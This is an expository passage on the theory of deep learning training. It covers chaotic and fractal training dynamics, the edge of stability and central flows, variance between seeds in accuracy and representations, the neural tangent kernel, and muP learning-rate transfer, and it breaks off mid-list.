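Another possibility is that there is no chaos at all. If two runs of the cubic rule start a millionth above and a millionth below 0, at the harmless learning rate of 0.3, the hump pushes them apart, and after about sixty steps one has settled near 1 and the other near −1. A tiny difference has changed the outcome, as it does for raindrops falling on either side of a mountain ridge. But two runs that start on the same side end up together, and neither behaves erratically. If the loss has many such ridges near a typical starting point, a small alteration could easily push a network across one. This would also fit the rapid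 fall in sensitivity, since a network already well inside a valley is harder to push out. However, nobody has shown that this happens in ResNet-20.

Whether training is chaotic also depends on the definition of chaos. Liang and Montúfar (2025) point out in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* that no definition is universally accepted, and a common one requires only that the outcome be sensitive to the starting point. Early training is chaotic by that standard. If chaos requires a positive Lyapunov exponent, the Butterfly Effect experiments do not establish it, so "sensitive" is the safer word.

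A theory that approximates the path of training makes small errors in the weights, and an error in the first few steps has the same effect as an experimenter changing the weights. If changing one weight can send the network to a different valley, an approximate theory is unlikely to predict which valley a given run will reach. But the networks in these experiments reached similar accuracy, so the average loss could still be predictable, even if two networks answer some individual questions differently.

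### Measured Lyapunov exponents

Other researchers have found exponential growth in small networks with high learning rates. In *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa (2024) trained a network with 83 weights to identify three species of iris from measurements of their flowers. They found hints of both regular and chaotic behaviour, depending on the learning rate.

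The 2025 experiments by Jiménez-González and colleagues are more extensive. Their main network had 50,890 weights and learned to recognise handwritten digits. They chose 50 random starting points, made several copies of each with every weight shifted by a tiny random amount, and watched them separate. At a learning rate of 10, far higher than usual, the average exponent was about 0.68. The gap therefore roughly doubled at every step, and in one example it grew exponentially for about 30 steps before levelling off. There was no such growth at low learning rates, and the change came between rates of 1 and 10.

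The network reached 90 per cent accuracy fastest at a learning rate of about 7.5, around the point where training had become chaotic from nearly every starting point. The chaos lasted only for the first few dozen steps, after which the network settled down and learned. At much higher learning rates it learned nothing useful. The same pattern appeared in networks with 83 to 789,258 weights.

*Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, reduced each state of a network with about 50,000 weights to a single number. These numbers were still enough to accurately estimate the Lyapunov exponent and the time after which two nearby runs no longer resemble each other. The spacings between the final states of nearby runs, once rescaled, also followed roughly the same distribution from every starting point. Nobody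 derived that distribution from first principles, but it is another example of a statistic that stays stable even though individual runs are erratic.

These measurements show that real training can be chaotic in the strict sense. But the networks were tiny by current standards and, unlike large models, were all trained on the entire dataset at every step. The measurements therefore don't establish that an exponent of 0.68 applies to the training of a language model.

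### Fractal boundaries

Training fails if the learning rate is raised far enough. In the one-weight quadratic example, the boundary between success and failure is a single learning rate. Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, studied this boundary for a network with 272 weights and one hidden layer of 16 neurons. He gave each of the two layers its own learning rate and trained the network from the same starting weights with millions of different pairs of rates. He mapped which pairs led to convergence and which to divergence, then zoomed in on the boundary about 50 times, doubling the magnification each time.

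The boundary kept showing new detail over more than ten powers of ten in scale, until the limits of computer arithmetic blurred the picture. The result held for several kinds of network, even when each training step used a small random batch of examples. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025), a later paper, gives the measured fractal dimensions of these boundaries as 1.17 to 1.98. A smooth curve has dimension 1, and a curve so crinkled that it fills an area has dimension 2. The later paper also reports fractal-like boundaries for transformers of the kind used in language models.

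*Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) shows that even a simple loss with one weight can produce a fractal boundary, if the ripples added to it are strong enough to make it curve downwards in places. No theory yet predicts in general when the boundary will become fractal, or how crinkled it will be.

Successful trials at neighbouring learning rates are a good guide to whether the next one will succeed away from such a boundary, but a poor one near it. Sohl-Dickstein saw fractal structure only at the boundary, and some stretches of the boundary cannot be fractal. For example, if the first layer barely learns, training reduces to linear regression, which has an exact solution. But developers can't ignore the boundary, because the best settings are typically close to the point where training becomes unstable.

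Liang and Montúfar replaced pictures with proofs for a much simpler problem, which is to find two numbers u and v whose product is a target y. The loss is (uv − y)²/2. If y = 1 and the two numbers start out equal, each of them follows the cubic rule from the earlier example. For almost every starting point, gradient descent succeeds below a critical learning rate and fails above it:

η* = min{ 1/|y|, 8 / (S + √(S² − 16y(uv − y))) }, where S = u² + v²

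For example, with y = 1 and a start at u = 3 and v = 1, the critical learning rate predicted entirely from first principles is about 0.438.

Yet the same theorem shows that the result becomes unpredictable at the boundary. Many pairs of numbers have the product y, and within any distance of a boundary point, however small, some starting points lead to a balanced pair and others to an arbitrarily unbalanced one. Some end at u = v = 0, which is not a solution unless y = 0. One can therefore calculate exactly where training stops succeeding, but predicting which solution a run will find near that boundary requires knowing its starting point exactly. The boundary is smooth in this problem, but it becomes fractal when the loss includes a penalty on large weights, as is common in practice.

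### The edge of stability

In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and four colleagues reported that full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole dataset at every step, typically drives itself to the limit of stability and stays there, even at the workable learning rates that developers normally choose. They called this the edge of stability. Simon and colleagues count the resulting levelling-off of the sharpness near 2/η among the simple empirical laws of deep learning.

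*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical example in which an image-recognition transformer was trained with a learning rate η of 0.01, so 2/η was 200. The sharpness rose past 200 at around step 2,900. The weights then began to bounce back and forth along the direction of greatest curvature, each bounce larger than the last, and the loss started to rise. If the curvature had been fixed, training would have diverged. Instead, the sharpness suddenly dropped below 200, the bounces died down, and training continued with the sharpness hovering around 200.

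To see why, write the current weights as w̄ + xu, where w̄ is the midpoint of the bounces, u is the direction of greatest curvature and x is the current displacement. The slope of the loss at that point is approximately

∇L(w̄) + xS(w̄)u + ½x²∇S(w̄)

Here ∇L is the slope of the loss, S is the sharpness and ∇S is the direction in which the sharpness rises fastest. Gradient descent moves against all three terms. The first gives ordinary progress downhill. The second produces the bouncing, but its effects cancel out over time because x keeps changing sign. The third contains x², which is never negative, so the bouncing caused by high sharpness always pushes the weights towards lower sharpness, and larger bounces push harder.

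In practice several directions often reach the limit together. Their bounces affect one another, and the detailed motion is often chaotic. Cohen and colleagues therefore stopped trying to follow individual bounces and looked for the average path instead. When a single direction is bouncing, x averages to zero but x² does not. Calling the average of x² σ², they obtained

dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

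The size of the bounces, σ², is still unknown, but only one value keeps the sharpness exactly at 2/η:

σ² = 2⟨∇S, −∇L⟩ / ‖∇S‖²

The numerator of this fraction measures how strongly ordinary descent would raise the sharpness. The stronger this tendency is, the larger the bounces must be to counteract it. A more general version handles any number of directions, and the resulting smooth path is called the central flow.

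The central flow stayed close to the actual weights over long stretches of training. It also predicted the smoothed loss and the average size of the bounces, even where the bounces looked erratic. The traditional approximation, which treats the steps as infinitely small, drifted away from the actual weights once training reached the edge of stability. The central flow predicts a path through the space of weights, which goes further than predicting the average loss, as in the cubic example.

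There are two reservations about calling the central flow a first-principles prediction. Its derivation has no constants fitted to the run, but the assumption that the sharpness will stay near 2/η comes from experiment. The central flow is also not a shortcut, because computing it means evaluating the network's loss and curvature all along the path. This takes so much computation that Cohen and colleagues tested only small networks and datasets.

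General conclusions from the central flow take less computation to apply. For instance, the learning rate η both sets the speed of training and keeps the weights in regions where the sharpness is at most 2/η. The loss never rises along the central flow, so temporary rises in the measured loss come from the bouncing and do not mean that training is undoing earlier progress.

### Where the central flow works

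Cohen and colleagues derived central flows for gradient descent and two adaptive optimizers, which adjust their own step sizes: RMSProp and a simplified version called Scalar RMSProp. RMSProp is the popular optimizer Adam without momentum, the feature that carries part of each step over into the next. The team tested six architectures, including transformers, on a subset of CIFAR-10 or an artificial sorting task.

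The predictions were less accurate at high learning rates and after very large spikes. They often failed in networks built from ReLUs, whose response has a sharp corner at zero. They also tended to be worse for cross-entropy, the loss normally used to train language models, than for squared error. At very high learning rates, some runs blew up in the middle of training, which never happened under the central flow. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether a corrected theory could handle such cases or whether the true path is too chaotic for that.

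Training becomes less orderly at still larger steps. Liang and Montúfar studied learning rates close to the critical one, higher than those in earlier work on the edge of stability. They observed chaos in both their product problem and deep ReLU networks trained on real data, in contrast to the stable behaviour seen at smaller steps. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, trained a small transformer at increasing step sizes. It first alternated between two states, and at larger steps the oscillation became irregular. The curvature was 5 to 14 per cent above 2/η in several directions, but training did not diverge. The curvature along the step taken equalled 2/η, so a sharpness slightly above the limit isn't a reliable sign that a run is about to fail. The transformer results come from a single preprint about a small model, run on a laptop.

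All these central flows assume full-batch training, which is their largest limitation. Developers of language models use a different random batch at each step, so the path depends on the order of the data as well as on the starting weights. Cohen and colleagues say it is unclear whether such a run oscillates around any single smooth path. They suggest that an equation might still predict the loss curve or the network's outputs, even if none can predict the path of its weights.

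## What repeats and what varies between training runs

Two networks can have different weights and still behave identically. For instance, they may differ only in the order of their neurons, and even a layer of 16 neurons has about 21 trillion possible orderings. In a ReLU network, doubling all the weights leading into a neuron and halving all those leading out of it also leaves every output unchanged. So when a tiny early change leads to different weights, as it did for Kwok and colleagues, we can't tell from that alone how differently the network will behave.

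Two training runs can produce networks that match in one respect and differ in another. The networks can have the same average score but fail in different cases, or give the same answers but have different internal representations, which are the patterns of activity that inputs produce inside a network. They may also agree on familiar inputs but disagree on unfamiliar ones.

### Average accuracy and individual answers

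Test accuracy usually varies very little between training runs. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained a small image-recognition network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the random seed. The networks' mean test accuracy was 94.42 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 percentage points. The best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart, which looks important because the two leading methods were less than one point apart for most of CIFAR-10's history.

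Most of the gap between runs arose because some seeds happened to produce networks that suited the particular test images, not because those networks were better overall. Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves and selected the quarter of runs that did best on the first half. On the second half, those runs beat the average by only 0.02 points.

Individual answers varied much more. One image was classified correctly in 36.2 per cent of runs, and another in 60.7 per cent. If the two results were independent, both answers would be right in 21.97 per cent of runs, and the actual figure was 21.83 per cent. Each image is therefore roughly like a separate toss of a biased coin, and the average of 10,000 tosses hardly varies even if many single tosses are unpredictable. Jordan calculated that independent tosses would give a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was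 0.149. The small excess implies that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images varied by only about 0.033 points between runs.

For tasks with two classes, Jordan also derived the spread between runs from the error rate. The derivation relies on a regularity that other researchers had found in experiments: among the images that 30 per cent of runs label "cat", about 30 per cent really are cats. Take all the images that a fraction q of runs label "cat". For the cats among them, a run is wrong with probability 1 − q, and for the rest, with probability q. Since a fraction q of them are cats, the average error rate is

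q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

The variance of a coin toss with probability q is q(1 − q), exactly half of this. If real quality barely differs between runs, the variance of the error rate measured on n test images is therefore about

error rate / 2n

With an error rate of 5 per cent and 10,000 images, the standard deviation is about 0.16 points. The formula was very accurate on 511 two-class tasks, which Jordan made by sorting CIFAR-10's ten classes into two groups in every possible way. With it, researchers don't have to train thousands of networks to find out how much they vary. But it isn't a first-principles prediction, because it requires the measured error rate of a trained network.

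This stability depends on training for long enough and at a suitable learning rate. When Jordan stopped training after 4 passes through the data instead of 64, real quality varied by 0.52 points. Doubling the learning rate from its best value made the variance of real quality about five times larger. Jordan conjectures that the best learning rate is generally the largest one at which the seed makes little difference to quality.

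Language models show a similar pattern. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers 50 language models, 45 of them newly trained, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. The seed determined the initial weights and which text went into each batch. With two exceptions, models of the same size reached similar accuracy and improved at similar points in training.

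Models trained from different seeds agreed only moderately on individual answers. Their Cohen's kappa was about 0.5, on a scale where 0 means two models agree no more often than chance and 1 means they always agree. On four-choice questions where chance agreement is 25 per cent, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer to about five questions in eight.

The two exceptions were both among the ten largest models. Their loss spiked during training, and they finished with unusually low accuracy. Summary statistics of their weights began to look abnormal long before their scores dropped, so these statistics might give an early warning. But when van der Wal and colleagues tried to predict final accuracy from part of a run, they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps. Ten runs are also too few to estimate precisely how common such failures are, since two failures in ten are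 compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 3 to 56 per cent.

All fifty models are tiny by current standards. Van der Wal and colleagues mention another team that trained ten models, each with 7 billion weights, from different seeds in 2024. But nobody can afford to train a leading model thousands of times. Its developers normally see the result of one run and have to guess what other runs would have produced.

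### Predicting a particular image

In diffusion models, even individual outputs can repeat between training runs. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, gave the same starting noise to models with different architectures and training procedures, all trained on CIFAR-10, and the models often produced nearly identical pictures. Even for the least similar pair of models, a program that detects copied images matched about 70 per cent of the pictures.

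When the training set is small, the models agree because they memorise it. Theory then gives the best guess at the clean image exactly, as an average of the training images, each weighted by how likely it is to have produced the noisy one. Zhang and colleagues found that the outputs of trained networks came very close to this average. With more training data, the models produced new images instead of copies but still agreed with one another.

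*A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2026) reports the same agreement between networks trained on two sets of 30,000 face photographs with no photograph in common. The generated faces resembled each other more than they resembled the nearest training photographs, so memorisation can't explain the agreement.

They traced much of the agreement to a formula that uses only the mean of the training images and their covariance, which records how much pixels vary and how they vary together. One can break the variation into independent directions, one of which might be roughly the overall brightness. If μ is the mean in one direction, λ the variance, σ the standard deviation of the starting noise and x its value, the finished image has the value

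μ + √(λ / (λ + σ²)) (x − μ)

The standard deviation of real images with noise added is √(λ + σ²), so the formula keeps an image the same number of standard deviations from the mean. If the starting noise is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean in brightness, the finished image is too.

The formula predicts a single output from first principles, since it is not fitted to any trained network. The prediction is only approximate, because real networks also learn details that a mean and covariance leave out. Wang and colleagues tested it by dividing the photographs so that the two sets had different means or variances. The networks then agreed much less, as the formula implies.

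Zhang and colleagues found little such agreement among GANs and VAEs, two older kinds of image generator. For a diffusion model, every noisy image has a single best reconstruction, which is the average of the clean images it could have come from. However, Wang and colleagues point out that rotating the space of starting noise in a GAN or VAE doesn't change the range of images, so the training objective doesn't determine which noise produces which image.

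When Zhang and colleagues used diffusion models to fill in missing parts of pictures, models with the same type of architecture still agreed, but transformers agreed much less with U-Nets, an older type. This may be because the task gives the networks inputs unlike those they were trained on, but nobody has confirmed it.

### Whether internal representations converge

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made the much broader claim that AI models are converging on a shared representation of reality, even when some learn from pictures and others from text. They reported that as vision and language models get larger, the distances between representations in one kind of model increasingly match those in the other. If a language model represents two captions as similar, for example, a vision model tends to represent the matching photographs as similar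 too. Such convergence would greatly help theorists, and Simon and colleagues count universal behaviour of this kind among their five lines of evidence that a theory is emerging.

However, larger models can look more alike for purely statistical reasons. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. First, common measures give wide networks positive similarity scores even when their representations are unrelated, unless the number of test inputs is much larger than the width. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which inflates the scores of deep networks because they have more pairs of layers that could match by chance.

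To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the photographs, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. Under linear CKA, a popular measure of overall similarity, the correction reduced the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. But the correlation stayed near 0.85 under a measure based only on whether each input has the same ten nearest neighbours in both models.

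Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on local neighbourhoods but not on global structure. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this conclusion confuses the difference between local and global structure with whether exact distances count, because the local measure ignored exact distances while the global measures depended on them. The paper introduces a global measure that also ignores exact distances. It joins all the inputs by the shortest possible set of links, then compares the links between two models. More capable models agreed more on this measure as well. Agreement weakened both locally and globally when the distances also had to match.

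The evidence supports the weaker claim that networks converge on which things are related. It gives much less support to convergence on how far apart those things are, so it counts against the original claim about distances.

Some of the similarity may not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) examines language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and reports a CKA score of 0.864 for randomly initialised models and 0.612 for trained ones. It attributes much of the similarity to shared architecture and argues that models represent inputs similarly but reason about them differently. The exact scores call for caution because width can easily inflate CKA.

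These studies compare different models, so they are only indirect evidence about seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues compared seeds directly. They trained simple classifiers to read grammatical and other linguistic information from their models' representations, and the classifiers did about equally well whatever the seed. This shows that the same information was available in each model, but not that each model arranged it the same way.

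### Equal scores from different rules

The random seed can greatly affect how a trained model behaves. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) took the language model BERT and trained it further 100 times, changing only the random seed, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 versions scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the standard test. But their accuracy ranged from 0.0 to 66.2 per cent on pairs of sentences in which the subject and object change places. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor".

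All 100 versions started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the starting weights of a small final layer and in how the examples were grouped during training. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the more successful versions used the grammar of the sentences, while the others used something closer to a list of the words in them. It also reports a 2022 finding by Juneja and colleagues that the two groups, which behaved very differently, lie in separate valleys of the loss.

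A training problem is underspecified when several solutions fit the training data and objective and perform equally well on the standard test. The random seed then determines which solution training produces. D'Amour and colleagues brought the term "underspecification" into wide use in 2020. A rule based on shared words, for instance, gives the right answer to most ordinary examples, so training does little to remove it.

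The coin-toss model also fails here, because one rule decides the answers to all 1,000 swapped sentences. If the answers were independent, accuracy would have a standard deviation of at most 1.6 points, which is too small to explain a range of 66 points. Averaging over more sentences of the same kind doesn't reduce this variation.

BERT is far smaller than current language models and learned from much narrower data, so the 66-point spread between its seeds may not apply to them. But image classifiers can also vary more between runs on unfamiliar inputs. When Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, their real accuracy on similar photographs had a standard deviation of 0.034 points. On sketches of the same kinds of object it was 0.257 points, more than seven times as large. That is still small, so unfamiliar inputs don't always produce large differences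 between runs.

Accuracy on familiar inputs can also be unstable between training runs. Jordan trained two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases, and real accuracy varied by 0.21 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. Jordan attributes the larger model's variation to unstable training.

### Single values or distributions

A theory that doesn't take the random seed as an input can predict a single value only for properties that barely depend on it. These include the average accuracy of a well-trained network on familiar data and, approximately, the picture a diffusion model makes from given noise. Which inputs a network represents as neighbours may also barely depend on the seed, but there is less evidence about this.

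A theory could at most give a probability, such as 36 per cent, that a classifier will give a particular answer to a difficult question. The same is true of whether a run will have a damaging spike in its loss, and whether it will acquire an ability that appears with only some seeds. Exact weights vary so much that even their distribution would be of little use without a way to group sets of weights that produce similar behaviour.

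Off-distribution behaviour can repeat or vary between training runs. A theory might predict it as a single value if the data and the learning rule strongly favour one solution, but has to give the odds of each solution if they leave two open. An average would be misleading, because if half the runs learned a solution that scored 0 per cent and half learned one that scored 60 per cent, no run would score the average of 30 per cent.

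## What infinitely wide networks predict about real ones

Theorists can calculate the whole distribution of outcomes over seeds for a neural network with infinitely many neurons in each hidden layer, without training it. Nobody can build such a network, but it may still be a good guide to real ones. Simon and colleagues compare this idealisation with the gas law PV = nRT, which relates a gas's pressure and volume to its temperature. Physicists derive the law for infinitely many molecules, and it describes real gases accurately.

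Infinite width simplifies the problem because random differences average out. If n neurons each contribute a random amount, their average varies between seeds by about 1/√n times as much as a single contribution does. That is 10 per cent for 100 neurons and 1 per cent for 10,000. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, so it behaves almost exactly as it would with infinitely many. The layers of a large language model are typically only thousands of neurons wide, so we can't assume that a real network behaves like an infinite one.

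### Replacing the weights with a kernel

Recall that one can write a trained network as the untrained one plus an endless series of corrections. Suppose only the first correction matters:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the vector of starting weights, and the gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) gives the rate at which the output on x changes with each weight. The output is now linear in the weights, though it can still be a complicated function of the input.

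Let the training examples be x₁ to x_N, with right answers y₁ to y_N, and let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors. One step of gradient descent then changes the weights by

−η Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ; θ₀)

Putting this into the first formula gives the change in the output on any input x:

Δf(x) = −η Σ K(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

K is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. Two inputs are similar under K if the same changes to the weights affect both outputs in the same way. When the output on one training example is too low, a training step raises the outputs on all inputs similar to it. We can calculate these changes from K and the current errors, without the weights.

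Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that if the weights are scaled in a certain way, then in the limit of infinite width K is the same for every seed and stays fixed during training. It then depends only on the network's depth, its nonlinearity and the size of its random starting weights, and one can compute it layer by layer without any training.

Suppose two training photographs have right answers 1 and 0, and K is 1 between each photograph and itself and 0.5 between the two. Training then corrects two patterns of error independently: the error in the average of the two answers, with strength 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and the error in their difference, with strength 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Each step multiplies each error by (1 − η × strength), which is the one-weight formula with the strength in place of the curvature. If η is 0.1 and both answers start at 0, twenty steps remove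 96 per cent of the error in the average but only 64 per cent of the error in the difference, so the answers are then about 0.80 and 0.16.

If training continues indefinitely, the network fits both photographs exactly, and its answer on any other input is

f(x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ K(x, xᵢ) (K⁻¹)ᵢⱼ yⱼ

where K⁻¹ is the inverse of the matrix of similarities between training examples. Statisticians call this kernel regression. A new photograph with similarity 0.8 to the first and 0.6 to the second would get the answer 0.67.

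This formula assumes that the outputs start at zero. In Jacot and colleagues' network they start at random values, which add a random term to the final outputs. Over many seeds, the outputs for a new input form a bell curve centred on the kernel regression result, while every seed gives the same output on a training example. The theory therefore predicts the average output for any input and how much it varies between seeds, even for inputs quite unlike the training data.

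It isn't always a shortcut, however. The 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 give a matrix of 2.5 billion similarities, which a computer can handle, but a billion examples would give 10¹⁸.

### Why the weights barely move

The derivation ignored all but the first correction. To see why this is justified, take a network with one hidden layer of n = 10,000 neurons and the output

f(x) = (1/√n) Σ aᵢ σ(wᵢx)

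where σ is the nonlinearity and the weights aᵢ and wᵢ start at random values of typical size 1. Each neuron contributes about 1/√n = 0.01 to the output. The signs are random, so most of the contributions cancel, and the total is about 0.01 × √10,000 = 1.

Training moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error, so the effects add up instead of cancelling. If every weight moves by δ, the output changes by about 10,000 × 0.01 × δ = 100δ. Changing the output by 1 therefore requires each weight to move by only about 0.01, or 1 per cent of its starting size. The next correction in the series contains δ² and comes to about 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.01, which is small enough to ignore. With a million neurons, both the movement of each weight and the next correction would be about 0.001.

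The activity of each hidden neuron also changes by only about 1 per cent. These activities are the network's features, the quantities it computes from the input and uses to produce its output. Training is called lazy when the features stay nearly fixed and rich when they change substantially. The earlier layers still contribute to learning in lazy training, because many tiny changes in them add up to a large change in the output.

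Narrow networks can be lazy too. Simon and colleagues reproduce a 2019 experiment in which a network of 200 neurons learns to imitate a network of three. When the experimenters multiplied the larger network's output by 30, the loss fell although the weights hardly moved. When they multiplied it by 0.1, the weights grew and lined up with the directions used by the three neurons.

### What the lazy limit gets right

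Jacot and colleagues trained networks of width 50 and 1,000 on four points of a circle, with ten random seeds per width. The trained functions were distributed much like the predicted bell curves, even at width 50.

The experimenters also tested the prediction that networks learn strong patterns first. On 512 images of handwritten digits, the strongest pattern was almost the same for every image and had a strength of 0.0457, compared with 0.00108 for the next. A network should therefore correct the overall level of its answers about 42 times as fast as it learns the second pattern. They gave networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000 a task that required learning only the second pattern. Wider networks followed the predicted path more closely. Narrower ones learned faster than predicted, probably because K grew during training instead of staying fixed.

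Theorists can also predict the test error of a lazy network, given the target function and the distribution of the data. Simon and colleagues credit several groups with this result, including Canatar and colleagues in 2021 and another team that included Jamie Simon in 2023. In the simplest case, with no noise and training to completion, each pattern of strength s has a learnability

L = s / (s + c)

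which is the fraction of the pattern that the network recovers on average. The number c is the same for all patterns, and its value makes the learnabilities add up to N, the number of training examples. If the target contains an amount v of each pattern, the average squared error on new inputs is approximately

[N / (N − ΣL²)] × Σ(1 − L)²v²

Suppose there are 10 patterns of strength 1, 1,000 patterns of strength 0.01, and 100 training examples. Then c is 0.1, and the learnability is 0.91 for each strong pattern and 0.09 for each weak one. Suppose also that always answering 0 gives an error of 1 on the target. Training reduces that error to about 0.01 if the target consists entirely of strong patterns, but only to 0.99 if it consists entirely of weak ones.

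This meets the standard for a first-principles prediction because the strengths come from the architecture and the data, nothing in the formula is fitted to trained networks, and the predictions match experiments closely. The same theory, applied to realistic data, also helps explain why networks tend to learn simple functions that work well on new examples.

### Why it overestimates the data that networks need

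The learnabilities can't add up to more than the number of examples, so a lazy network has to spread its examples over all patterns of similar strength, including those irrelevant to the task. Suppose each input is a list of 1,000 numbers, and the target is the square of one particular weighted sum of them. The NTK of an ordinary fully connected network doesn't favor that sum over any other. There are 500,500 ways to multiply two of the numbers, counting squares, so the lazy network needs hundreds of thousands of examples to learn the target well.

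A rich network can learn which weighted sum matters and concentrate on it. Simon and colleagues cite proofs that such networks learn some targets of this kind from fewer examples than any kernel method needs, and they say the lazy theory often overestimates the data required. The lazy theory may still suit fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished language model to a new task, because recent evidence suggests that the model stays close to linear in its weights. But it can't explain how the model acquired useful features in the first place.

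### A limit in which features change

The weights barely move in the lazy limit because of the factor 1/√n in front of the output. Several teams realised that the factor could be 1/n instead. With 10,000 neurons, the starting output is then about 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01, and it tends to zero as the width grows. Moving every weight by δ changes the output by 10,000 × 0.0001 × δ = δ. At any width, each weight then has to move by about 1, which is as large as its starting value, to change the output by 1. The learning rate must be larger to allow this movement, because the slopes are smaller.

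Infinitely wide networks can therefore be rich as well as lazy. Theorists describe a rich one by the distribution of its neurons, much as physicists describe a gas by the distribution of its molecules' speeds. But K changes throughout a rich network's training, so the kernel regression formula doesn't apply, and there is usually no simple formula for the trained network.

In 2021 Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked out how to keep networks of any depth in the rich limit. They wrote each setting as a constant times a power of the width, for example a learning rate of η = η₀ × widthᶜ, and asked which powers keep training stable while still letting the features change. The result is the maximal update parameterization, or muP.

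The reasoning is simplest for Adam, an optimizer that changes every weight by roughly the learning rate, η, at each step, whatever the size of the gradient. In a network of width n, each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of n inputs. The changes to its n weights mostly push the sum in the same direction, so the sum changes by about nη. To keep this change from growing with the width, η must be proportional to 1/n. Widening the network from 256 to 4,096 therefore requires dividing the hidden layers' learning rate by 16.

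The embedding layer, unlike the hidden layers, looks up a list of numbers for each word or piece of a word rather than summing over n inputs, so its learning rate should be the same at every width. If engineers use one learning rate for the whole network, a rate low enough for the hidden layers of a wide model is too low for the embeddings, which hardly learn.

### Copying settings from a small model

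These rules are useful because developers can't afford to train a huge model repeatedly to find the best learning rate. If performance as a function of η₀ approaches a fixed curve as the width grows, the best η₀ also approaches a fixed value. Developers can then find it on a small model and use it for a large one.

Yang and colleagues tested this in *Tensor Programs V* (2022). Under the standard scheme, the best learning rate for a simple image classifier shifted by roughly a factor of ten between width 256 and width 8,192, and the best rate for the narrowest network made the widest one perform very badly. Under muP, the best learning rate stayed about the same across widths.

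Their largest experiment used a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights and a width of 4,096. They tried random combinations of settings on a model of width 256 with about 40 million weights, and copied the best combination to the large model. The search took 7 per cent as much computation as training the large model once. The large model reached a loss of 1.98 on held-out text, compared with 2.03 when they retrained GPT-3 with its original settings. It did about as well on a range of tests as the published GPT-3 model with 13 billion weights.

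Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the two models also differed in ways other than muP. The retrained baseline accidentally used a different form of attention, and the new model used more precise arithmetic because training kept diverging without it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from these differences. A smaller translation experiment is more convincing. With the same computing budget, copying settings from a model a quarter as wide gave a median score of 35.33, compared with 35.00 for tuning the full model directly. Copying settings without muP made training diverge.

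Since engineers still find η₀ by trial and error, muP is only partly a first-principles method.

### What later users found

Researchers are still extending muP to new designs. Chickering, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GQA-μP*, derived the rules for grouped-query attention, a cheaper form of the attention used in language models, and noted that such rules can be hard to derive for new architectures. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) reports that learning rates also transfer between widths in mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many sub-networks for each piece of text. *σTransfer* (2026) applies the same idea to the settings used to estimate a model's uncertainty.

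Keeping the best learning rate stable across model sizes does not guarantee a better model. *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026) compares muP with an ordinary scheme on models with about 10 million to 500 million weights. The best learning rate varied by a factor of two under muP and five under the ordinary scheme, but the ordinary scheme gave a lower loss at every size.

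Transfer can also depend on details outside the original theory. Developers often use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In the usual version, the shrinkage is proportional to the learning rate, so when muP lowers the learning rate for a wide layer, it also weakens the decay. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) found that transfer in language models with up to a billion weights required a version of weight decay that doesn't depend on the learning rate. According to *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), recent research suggests that muP helps mainly early in training unless developers adjust the weight decay.

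Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, tested which part of muP produces its benefit. With the optimizer AdamW, muP differs from the standard scheme in four ways, so they trained language models with all 16 combinations of these differences. Nearly all the benefit came from giving the embedding layer a higher learning rate. With this one change, hyperparameters transferred about as well under the standard scheme as under muP. Training with muP became unstable when this change was left out.

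This result is partly a success for the theory, which had correctly implied that the embeddings needed a higher learning rate. But Kalra and Barkeshli call the existing theory inadequate, because its assumptions don't hold in practice:

- The derivation fixes the number of training steps while the width goes to infinity, whereas real models train for many more steps than they have neurons in a layer.
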